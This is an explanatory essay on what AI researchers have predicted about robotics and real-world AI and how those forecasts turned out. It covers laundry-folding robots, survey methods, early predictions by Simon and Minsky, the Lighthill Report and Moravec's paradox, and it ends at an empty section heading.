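# What AI researchers have believed about the difficulty of robotics and real-world AI, and how those beliefs have fared

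## What does it mean to say that an AI application is hard, and how can expert opinion on it be known?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do with their senses, judgment and skill. Researchers have pursued it since the 1950s, and for about as long they have told the public when to expect machines that drive, clean, diagnose or handle paperwork. Investors, governments and people choosing a career act on these predictions. But a prediction can be unclear about what the researcher expects to happen, and it rarely comes with any sign of whether other researchers agree.

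When AI researchers call an application hard, they nearly always mean that it is far off. A researcher who calls household robots hard, for example, expects many years of work before one is any good. People who survey experts to measure difficulty usually ask for a date or a number of years, so it matters a great deal which event they ask about.

### Four claims that sound alike

Folding laundry is a useful example because engineers have worked on it in public for well over a decade. The international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed mechanism that moves itself or other things with some degree of autonomy, meaning that it can perform its intended tasks from what it senses, without human intervention. Cloth is difficult for a robot to handle because it sags when lifted and wrinkles when pressed, and a grip slightly off target changes its whole shape.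 But a dropped shirt does not break and a botched fold hurts nobody, which is why several makers of home robots have started with laundry, as 中村 (2026) explains in *家庭用ロボットは、なぜ洗濯物たたみから始まるのか*.

Someone who says that robots can now fold laundry may mean that researchers have found a method that solves the problem or part of it. Before 2010, researchers had shown that a robot could fold a towel with standard factory techniques if the towel started in a known position, but nobody had a dependable way of getting it into that position from a heap. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, then found one, using a vision method that locates the corners of a cloth from its geometry, whatever its colour or texture.

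Or they may mean that a demonstration works, that is, that a system has done a task at least once under conditions its makers chose. *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* (Ness, 2010) reports that a two-armed research robot using the Berkeley team's method succeeded in all 50 trials with towels it had never handled. That result is impressive, but it covers only towels, on a laboratory table, with no time limit. Torrone noted in *Towel folding robot* that the team's video plays at 50 times real speed, so a minute of video shows 50 minutes of folding.

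A stronger claim is that a deployment pays. A system is deployed when it routinely does a task for people who rely on it or pay for it, and the deployment pays if it is worth more than it costs. Many machines are never deployed. Laundroid, a Japanese folding machine, attracted high hopes but never went on sale because its makers could not overcome its cost and unreliability. Weave Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, delivered a folding robot to customers in California, and New Atlas' *This robot can fold your laundry* gives the price as $7,999, or $450 a month. Those payments show that the robot is in use, but whether the business makes money also depends on what Weave spends on the machines and on the staff who help them.

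The calculation is simpler for industrial laundries. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that the French start-up Gobano Robotics claims its robot folded towels through an 18-hour shift with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace. That shift equals about twelve hours of one person's folding. A laundry owner can compare twelve hours of wages with the cost of the robot, and a slow machine may well cost less.

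Finally, someone may mean that machines have taken over enough work to change wages, prices or output across a whole country. A robot in one laundry does not have that effect, and neither do robots in a few hundred households.

### Why a forecast of one is not a forecast of the next

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, thinks people confuse claims like these and so predict wildly wrong dates. His August essay *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) distinguishes four time scales.

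Brooks argues that new research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and some need much longer. The first computational model of a neuron appeared in 1943, but networks descended from it didn't take over image labelling until 2012. Hype moves much faster. In mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for "AI agents", and a year later almost all the AI advertising he saw on buses was about them. Deployment at scale, which he measures from a solidly engineered product to mass adoption, typically takes twenty years or more for software, even though extra copies cost nothing to make, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale. His examples include domestic electrification and container shipping.

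Brooks's clocks do not match the four claims one for one. The research clock runs until there is a solid demonstration, and hype is not a stage of development, though it does explain why a laboratory result can feel like an economic event. The deployment clock starts only once there is a solid product, and Brooks gives no figure for the time between the demonstration and the product. Folding robots have spent some sixteen years in that period, from Berkeley's towel-folding robot in 2010 to Weave's customers in 2026, and they may not have reached a solid product yet, since Weave itself labels its robot an early-release prototype.

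The intervals are independent because different things delay each one. A demonstration depends on an idea, while deployment depends on manufacturing cost, supply chains, customer support, and whether customers will change how they work. A researcher may be an excellent judge of the idea but have no special knowledge of the rest. Someone who predicted in 2005 that a robot would fold unfamiliar towels by 2010 would have been right, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that households could buy one by 2012.

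The distinction deserves more trust than the particular numbers, because Brooks picked his own examples and has not counted how often technologies beat or miss his intervals. *Deployment at scale takes decades* adds only one more case, a contribution of his own that took thirty years to start becoming practical. When a reader asked under the August essay whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every technology he had listed. He may be right about the past, but that doesn't settle whether the cycles are getting shorter. Even if they are, the intervals remain separate, and a date for the end of one is little help in predicting the end of the next.

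### Reliability, transfer and the person at the other end

Reliability, the share of attempts that succeed without human help, is one of the two properties that matter most in turning a demonstration into a deployment. Sunday, an American company with a home robot named Memo, reported in July 2026 that the robot had folded and stacked 778 of 785 garments by itself in rooms it had not seen before. That is a reliability of 99.1%, and the median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment. The figures come from the company's own *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) and exclude socks and underwear.

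Even at a 99.1% success rate per garment, failures add up over a load of laundry. If a load holds fifteen garments and each fold succeeds or fails independently, the chance of folding them all without a failure is 0.991 to the fifteenth power, or about 87%, so roughly one load in eight would contain a garment the robot could not fold. At 90% per garment, which would still be good enough for an impressive video, the robot would fold only about one load in five without a failure. Much of what practitioners mean by "hard" is the difficulty of gaining those last few percentage points.

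Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks not seen in training. A robot can look finished and still have almost none, as an experiment by the company Sunday shows. Sunday tested its robot foundation model, which is trained on broad data and then adapted to control robots on particular tasks. The company kept the task-specific training the same, varied how much of the broad data the model was trained on first, and measured each success rate over 50 trials.

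| Share of the broad training data | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

In the familiar room, the two robots performed almost equally well, succeeding 96% and 100% of the time. In a new setting, the robot that scored 96% fails six times out of seven. Sunday concludes that demonstrations are a poor measure of progress, and proposes that developers publish any success rate with the range of conditions it covers and the extra work each new site requires. The proposal is sensible, although Sunday has a product to sell and its result covers only one chore.

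Transfer matters more in homes than in factories, which can arrange the parts, lighting and people to suit the machine. Homes differ from one another and have children in them, so Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) ranks home service among the settings that demand the most dexterity and safety from a humanoid robot.

Human help complicates all these figures, and it comes in two forms. In remote assistance, a distant person advises or instructs a machine that otherwise acts by itself. A worker looking through the folding robot's camera might tell it that it is holding a pillowcase, and the robot would then work out its own movements. In teleoperation, the distant person controls the robot's movements directly. Weave's robot folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops on its own, but it needs help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases, and a member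 of staff may take over its arms for five to ten seconds to correct a fold.

The rules for self-driving vehicles make the same distinction. Industry guidance from AVSC (2023), the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, limits remote assistance to guidance, suggestions or recommendations, without direct control of the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body, records an earlier definition of remote driving as the real-time performance of the driving task by a remote driver. Teleoperation also has legitimate uses. Stanford University explains that developers of humanoid robots usually get their training data by recording people who steer the machines. Teleoperation becomes misleading when an audience mistakes the person's skill for the robot's.

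Even an honest company can report human help in a way that is hard to compare. In the autumn of 2026, Sunday put its robot Memo into 20 homes, where it handled 1,860 garments over 121 folding sessions. The company's headline figure was that 99.8% of task time needed no teleoperation (周, 2026, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*). This share of time does not measure reliability, which is a share of attempts. At the average pace Sunday reported in July, 1,860 garments take about 72 hours, 0.2% of which is just under nine minutes. That could be three rescues of nearly three minutes each or about fifty of ten seconds, and a household would notice the difference. 周 gives the average intervention as under three minutes, which fits either case.

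### Where evidence of expert opinion comes from

Nobody can look up what AI researchers believe. There are four usual ways of finding out, and each goes wrong in its own manner.

Large surveys put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of researchers. The best-known is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run repeatedly among researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Surveying so many people limits the influence of a vocal minority. The main weakness is that most respondents answer quickly and outside their own specialty. Someone who works on translation software may never have watched a robot try to fold laundry, but their guess about when robots will manage it counts as much as a roboticist's. Researchers also choose whether to reply, and those with strong views may be more likely to do so.

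Repeated panels question the same people each time, so a change in the answers is more likely to reflect a change of mind than a change of respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments). A panel has to be small enough to manage, so the organisers' choice of members affects the results from the start. Over the years, the members who stay may also come to differ from those who drop out.

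Anyone can check dated public predictions later, but the people who make them are seldom typical, and what counts as fulfilling a prediction tends to change before the date arrives. Brooks is unusually conscientious. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of dated predictions, and he has scored them publicly every year since. One was that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He had meant cars that truly drove themselves, but in a 2026 post, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he agreed to count services in which a remote worker can step in, which makes the prediction easier to refute. In the same post he reserved the right to claim accuracy where something arrives early but in a different form from the one its promoters promised, which works in his favour. Both decisions are defensible, but a different judge could have scored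 the same facts differently.

Many of Brooks's predictions say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they can fail only if the event comes too soon. For example, he predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. With the share below 8.5% in 2025, he calls the prediction both solid and "probably wildly optimistic". It will count as correct whether the share reaches 30% in 2028 or in 2060. A good record on such predictions shows that a forecaster was right to doubt the enthusiasts, but it is much weaker evidence that he could predict the date.

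Informal polls, such as a show of hands at a robotics workshop or a vote on social media, cost little and sometimes reach specialists who would be outnumbered in a big survey. But usually nobody knows who voted or how they understood the question, and in a show of hands people can see how their neighbours vote, which may influence them.

### Median, spread and consensus

Whatever their source, forecasts usually reach the public as a single number, the median. This is the middle answer, with half the respondents giving a lower value and half a higher one. Analysts prefer it to the average because one person who answers "a thousand years" barely changes it. But the median doesn't show how far apart the answers are.

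Here is an invented example. Two groups of ten researchers say how many years will pass before a robot can fold any household's laundry.

| | Answers in years, in order | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12, 13, 13, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 17, 18 | 15 | 13 to 17 |
| Group B | 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 25, 40, 50, 60, 60 | 15 | 4 to 50 |

The median answer is 15 years in both groups, so a headline giving that figure would be accurate for either. But only Group A has a consensus, in the sense that most of its members gave roughly the same answer. In Group B, nobody gave an answer within nine years of 15. Half of them think the robot is nearly here, and the other half expect to wait for decades. Readers can't tell from a median alone whether experts agree. They also need a measure of spread, such as the one in the last column.

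One person's change of mind can also move Group B's median much more than Group A's. If one member of Group B moves from 5 years to 25, the group's median jumps from 15 to 25, although the other nine members have not changed their forecasts. If one member of Group A moves from 15 to 18, the median shifts by only six months. A large swing between surveys can therefore come from a few people changing their forecasts when the profession is divided.

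Agreement also differs from confidence. Every member of Group A might add that the true figure could easily be 5 or 50, so they would share a best guess but all be very unsure of it. People who agree can also all be wrong, particularly if they trained in the same laboratories and watched the same demonstrations.

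## What did the first generations of AI researchers expect, and what happened?

AI became a field of its own around 1956, when several of its founders met for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Over the next fifteen years, some of them publicly predicted when machines would be as capable as people. Nearly all the dates they gave have now passed, so anyone can check the predictions.

### Three famous predictions

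On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, gave the banquet address at a meeting of American operations researchers. He had written the text with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion", provided the rules let it compete, and that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". He made two more ten-year predictions, about mathematics and psychology.

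The best chess programs of 1968 still played well below master level, and no machine won the world title until Deep Blue did in 1997, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous website that scores AI forecasts. Simon had predicted this would take ten years, but it took forty. Chess mattered to the early researchers because many of them believed that explaining great chess would explain the core of human thought (Muehlhauser 2016, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*). That belief was also wrong, since Deep Blue could only play chess.

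Simon never retracted his 1957 predictions. In *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, a 1998 email exchange with William Rapaport, he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He added that he would make them again in the same position, and that some people never seem to learn.

Simon's other famous forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser traced it to a text of 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. He also found that the surrounding passage changes the forecast's meaning. Simon expected comparative advantage to divide the work, with machines taking the jobs where their lead over people was greatest and people keeping those where it was smallest, even if machines could also do them. He thought people would keep work that needs "flexible manipulation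 of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough", such as some manual labour and driving earth-moving machinery, and services that depend on meeting customers face to face.

Simon's technical prediction failed badly. The historian Daniel Crevier judged that the intelligent machine looked no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years before. Simon's economic prediction, that rough manual work would stay with people, did much better, though he was wrong about the reason. He thought machines would be capable of this work but more useful elsewhere, when in fact no machine could do it.

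Marvin Minsky, who helped to found AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This forecast is harder to score than the one about chess, because a generation has no fixed length and Minsky gave no test for "substantially". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, and by any ordinary reading the forecast failed. In 1984, more than halfway through that generation, Minsky argued that the AI programs then on sale relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

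### A summer of vision and a robot named Shakey

Researchers' plans also showed what they expected. On 7 July 1966 Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, circulated a plan for the laboratory's summer workers. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed programs that would divide a camera image into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and then name the objects by matching them against a stored vocabulary.

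The July target was a scene of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders, with each face in one plain colour or texture, against an even background. In August the group planned to move on to patterned surfaces, such as a cigarette packet with writing on it, and busier backgrounds, and then to tools and cups. Papert assigned each part of the problem, such as finding regions, tracing their boundaries or recognising curves, to one or more named people.

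Papert's aim for the summer of 1966 was to build "a significant part of a visual system". People often retell this as a plan to solve computer vision in one summer, but even his smaller aim was far too ambitious. *Summer Vision Programs*, by one of the summer's programmers, describes some of the code the work produced. More than four years later, in December 1970, Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, a request to the Pentagon's research agency, still had a section called "The Vision Project". In 1973 Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's longest-established AI group at Edinburgh, listed the recognition of "a limited set of objects" among his own laboratory's achievements. The theory he chose to explain in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) covered line drawings of flat-sided solids, which don't include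 the cup that Papert had hoped to reach by the end of August 1966.

Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California, combined vision with movement and planning. Michie describes a typical problem for its planning program, in which several connected rooms contained boxes and a wedge. The robot had to work out how to push these objects so that a box ended up in a particular room, without the wedge ever sharing a room with a box. If something went wrong, the system had to detect it and, if possible, repair the plan. It also stored plans that worked and reused parts of them.

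Shakey's planning was a real advance in machine reasoning, but its makers had chosen the rooms, the objects and the task for the demonstration. The robot was much worse at moving than at planning. Crevier wrote that it could barely get along a straight corridor.

The public heard a different account in 1970, when the journalist Brad Darrach told readers of *Life* magazine that such a machine could roam the Moon for months, collecting rocks and laying bridges over crevices. He also quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. People still cite the quotation as proof of the period's folly, but Minsky denied saying it. Bertram Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never showed Darrach the robot working. Muehlhauser distrusts the article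 because it contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald." The predictions that Simon and Minsky published under their own names are much safer evidence of what researchers expected.

### What 67 computer scientists expected in 1972

A 1972 poll shows how far others in the field shared Simon's and Minsky's views. Michie published the results in February 1973. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50 (figures are rounded). The median estimate was therefore between 20 and 50 years, or between 1992 and 2022.

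Respondents were also asked, in a separate question, how many years it would take to see "significant industrial spin-off". They could therefore expect useful factory machines long before a machine with human intelligence, a distinction that Simon's and Minsky's slogans did not make. Michie had reason to take the industrial question seriously, because a robot at Stanford could already assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws, entirely by touch. Industrial laboratories in America and Japan were also starting similar projects. He also reported the hope that intelligent automation would let factories make varied, one-off goods, as craftsmen once had.

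Another question was about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who replied called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

The typical respondent to the poll was much more cautious than Simon or Minsky, and less optimistic than the field's reputation suggests. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarked that the respondents don't seem especially optimistic, and that almost three-quarters of them had not yet been proved wrong. The 20-to-50-year window has since closed, in 2022, and researchers did not generally agree that any machine had reached adult human intelligence by then. So 59% of the sample gave dates that were too early.

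The poll is limited evidence about the whole period. It came sixteen years after Dartmouth, when disappointment had already set in, and the same people might have given much earlier dates in 1962. Nobody seems to have asked them how confident they were. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the published account gives almost no detail about the method, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so we have no other survey from the period to compare it with.

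### The sceptics

Doubts had appeared in print from the start. In 1958 the journal that carried Simon's speech printed a *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, which offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had been at Dartmouth, said in 1961 that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually hard for computers and might need a different kind of machine. Muehlhauser points out that most early AI papers gave no timetable, and that doubters may have had less reason to write one down.

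The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough case against these expectations in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that human skill depends mostly on unconscious know-how that people cannot spell out as rules. AI programs at the time consisted of explicit rules for manipulating symbols. If Dreyfus was right, adding more rules would never produce human skill, however well the programs did on tidy problems.

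AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus, and when they did, they often got him wrong. In a 1968 memo, Papert attributed to him the claim that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Muehlhauser went back to Dreyfus's report expecting it to be weak, but concluded that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he had fifty years of hindsight. He also notes that Dreyfus tended to write "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the time. The distinction matters now because programs that learn from examples run on digital computers and don't need anyone to write out the rules.

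The most damaging criticism came from the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests for AI funding, and asked Lighthill, an outsider to the field, for his opinion. He spent two months on it. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains several replies.

Lighthill saw respectable if disappointing progress in two kinds of work, practical automation and computer models of the nervous system. He was scathing about the research meant to connect them, which he called "Building Robots" and which included chess programs as well as machines with arms and cameras. These machines needed a discouraging amount of computer time just to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes against a fairly plain background. Hand-eye coordination had proved forbiddingly complicated,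 even at the level an octopus can learn. Meanwhile, ordinary control engineering had produced an automatic landing system for large aircraft, and the British authorities were satisfied that it would fail less than once in ten million times.

Lighthill mainly blamed a general problem, the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among ten actions at every step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead. He found that programs escaped the explosion only when people supplied them with detailed knowledge about one narrow problem, so he concluded that the general-purpose program was "as remote as ever".

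Michie agreed about the combinatorial explosion and illustrated it with a puzzle. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the remaining 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes. A program that tries every arrangement would take far too long on a large board. A person who notices that each domino covers one black and one white square, and that the missing corners are the same colour, sees at once that it can't be done. Michie conceded that nobody had written a program that could find such a shortcut for itself, but he thought research should aim at this ability. Lighthill thought it unrealistic to expect general systems with a large store of knowledge to learn effectively before the end of the century.

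In his reply to Lighthill, Michie complained that Lighthill had listed the leading American researchers among the people who helped with the survey only because he had read their papers. Michie also rejected the label "Building Robots", writing that a laboratory robot is test equipment for theories of intelligence, much as a wind tunnel is for aerodynamics. John McCarthy, who had started Stanford's AI project, objected that Lighthill's scheme left out what most people in the field thought they were doing, which was studying problems and ways of solving them as a subject in its own right. McCarthy added that Lighthill had given no argument for the scheme, although several British researchers had told him plainly that they saw things differently.

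These complaints about the survey are fair, but they defend the purpose of the research and do not refute most of Lighthill's account of the robots. Michie himself had written that robotics looks like the simplest branch of AI but is really the most complex, an early form of what became known as Moravec's paradox. He thought a flight to the Moon and back was easier to program than an errand to the tobacconist, on which the stairs might be blocked and the door locked.

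Lighthill's own forecast, which he limited to the next twenty-five years, was fairly accurate. He expected progress in specialised systems with extensive knowledge of one subject, and continued failure for general ones. The period ended in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess. In Britain, his survey led the academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

### Smaller promises in the 1980s

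When funding returned, it went mainly to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to one narrow job. The first commercial success, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. AI industry sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

The boom produced many exaggerated claims, but few were about human-level machines. In the largest collection available, Muehlhauser found only three individual forecasts of such machines made between 1971 and 1992. Older researchers had learned to be careful. In 1978 McCarthy told a reporter that domestic robots were between five and 500 years away, a range so wide that almost any outcome would fit it, including the laundry-folding robots now in Californian homes. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the excitement, Drew McDermott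 warned his colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI Winter", a term still in use.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, AI is always twenty years away. The predictions of I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on codes and early computers, roughly fit that pattern. In 1959 he predicted a useful artificial brain in about twenty years. In 1962 he guessed 1978, which was sixteen years away, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, which was twenty-four years away.

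In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the joke on a larger scale, using 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, a body concerned with the future of advanced AI. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. He and Sotala then compared how far away experts and non-experts had predicted human-level AI to be.

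Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert ones (39%) placed AI 16 to 25 years in the future. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts added nothing of value on this question. They also tested the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little sign of it. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

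The finding about experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", not whether the forecaster was an expert. "Expert authority" meant a specialist's bare intuition or a layman's appeal to specialists, so an AI researcher who gave reasons for a date would have counted as a non-expert. The roboticist Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Good all appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the waiting times with the forecasters in four groups. One of these, "AGI researchers", consists of those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full breadth of human ability.

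| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, and the AGI researchers were the most hopeful. But the collection includes only 13 AGI researchers, so 54% of them is seven people. Armstrong still saw a tendency in every group except "others" to favour dates 10 to 25 years away, though nearly three-quarters of the ordinary AI researchers chose dates outside that range.

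AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version of the collection without duplicates or whole surveys entered as single predictions. The median wait among the remaining 65 predictions was 30 years. If forecasters had been closing in on a real date, the wait should have shrunk by about a year each year. AI Impacts found almost no relation between when people made a prediction and how long they expected to wait (a correlation of 0.13). So the typical wait was longer than the joke's twenty years, but the predicted date tended to recede, as the joke says. The evidence that it receded is weak, because most of the predictions came from a single span of twenty years.

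All six forecasts from before 1980 gave waits shorter than the median. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, each forecast would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and all six would have done so with a probability of one in 64, or 1.6%. However, these forecasters had chosen to publish a date. AI Impacts compared later public statements with surveys of similar people and found that survey respondents gave dates about a decade further off, as would be expected if people with exciting forecasts are more eager to announce them. In the 1972 poll, too, the largest group expected to wait more than fifty years, but none of its members became well known for that forecast.

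## Why did researchers come to think that physical skill is harder than reasoning?

By the early 1980s computers could play strong chess and configure orders for other computers, yet no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a toddler. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had worked on a mobile robot with vision at Stanford in the 1970s, wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. The claim that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning is now called Moravec's paradox, though it seems paradoxical only if we expect the same things to be hard for machines and people.

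Two of Moravec's contemporaries made related points. Marvin Minsky wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." Rodney Brooks recalled in *Flesh and Machines* (2002) that early researchers had treated intelligence as whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They did not count telling a cup from a chair, because a four-year-old could do it. Brooks had responded in the 1980s by building robots that sensed and acted without any reasoning. Moravec's claim is about machines, Minsky's is about how poorly people know their own minds, and Brooks's is about how researchers chose their problems, so one could be right and the others wrong.

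### Evolution's head start

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that the brain's sensory and motor regions hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", whereas abstract thought is "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Natural selection has made people so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice the effort, so they mistakenly think these skills are simple.

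People are much worse at arithmetic than at seeing. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) pointed out that a person doing long sums struggles to handle one digit a second, even with tens of billions of neurons at work. If the brain were rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outcompute early computers a million times over. Early computers looked brilliant at sums because people are terrible at them, but a robot with a camera has to compete with people at seeing, which is what they do best.

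Moravec (1976) made an early attempt to quantify the difference in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*. He estimated that the human visual system performs about 10,000 simple operations a second, such as picking out edges, each on an image of a million points. A PDP-10, a research computer of the time, needed about 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Even after allowing for the computer's flexibility, he estimated that matching human vision would take 100,000 PDP-10s. Moravec thought electronics could close the gap within a decade. But in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he reported that advanced robots had been stuck for several decades at about a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

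John McCarthy, who had founded the laboratory where Moravec worked, disagreed with him. Moravec recalls in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) that McCarthy thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note in McCarthy's files, adds that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

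Each side was partly right. Machine vision improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers ran learning methods on graphics processors, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. The processors supplied the computing power Moravec had wanted. But the main ideas behind the learning methods were not established until the 1980s, which suggests that more power alone would not have been enough in 1976.

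A lack of computing power no longer explains why robots lag behind people. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) estimated that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second. A single H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI, runs at a similar speed. The leading AI systems also learn from far more data than a person does. Erdil concluded that where the brain still does better, it must use better methods.

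He also argued that evolution cannot have encoded the skills themselves in our genes. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes, while the connections in a brain hold about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution could instead improve the brain's layout and its way of learning, along with equipment such as eyes.

In Erdil's version, evolution has heavily refined a skill only if it is both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Basic communication is old, but being good at it gives an animal little advantage when the rest of its species is bad at it. That would explain why computers exchange information so much faster than people do. The theory's evidence is weak because Erdil uses machines' poor performance at some tasks to infer that evolution found better designs, when the theory is supposed to explain that poor performance. He accepts that this evidence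 isn't decisive and calls his account speculative.

### Skills that nobody can put into words

Hubert Dreyfus argued against early AI that programmers cannot write rules for skills people cannot explain. His argument would also account for the paradox. People can recognise a friend's face or catch a ball without being able to say how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up in 1966 as "We can know more than we can tell". Algebra is different because people learn it as explicit rules.

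This explanation was good as long as programmers wrote the rules. In 2013, when Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers might take over, they still assumed that programmers would have to plan for every contingency. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* points out that later methods, which learn from examples, overturned that assumption. Robots can learn movements from examples too, but recordings of movement are much scarcer than photographs or text. The difficulty for robots is now largely in collecting enough examples of a skill rather than in describing it.

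### Contact, force and soft things

A robot hand moves or deforms whatever it touches, and the object pushes back, whereas a program that misreads a photograph doesn't change the photograph. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, explains the problem with a distinction he first drew in 1991. A machine is situated if it responds directly to the world around it, and embodied if it has a body whose actions immediately affect what it senses. A talking robot face that responds to a person's words and expressions is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that is thrown into the air and moves its limbs to stop itself spinning, sensing only its own motion, is embodied but not situated.

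A robot helping a frail person out of bed must detect when the person is reaching for support and control how hard it pushes back. Brooks thinks that current training methods ignore forces and inertia or try to cancel them out, and so treat robots like characters in a video game.

Warehouse grippers offer some evidence for his view. A suction cup bends to fit the object, so the robot only has to choose where to place it. Brooks reports that over eight years suction grippers have become much better at picking things from jumbled piles, helped by packaging firms that choose plastic bags the suction won't tear. Jointed hands have improved very slowly over the same period. A robot with either kind of gripper has to find an object in the pile, so the difference probably comes from how hard it is to control the contact.

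Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he is not a neutral judge of machines with legs and fingers. Sunday, a home-robot company, claims a 99.1% success rate at folding garments, which also counts against the idea that learning methods cannot handle soft objects at all. But the difficulty of physical contact helps explain why researchers solved some grasping problems much sooner than others, which evolution cannot explain.

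### Mistakes that cannot be undone

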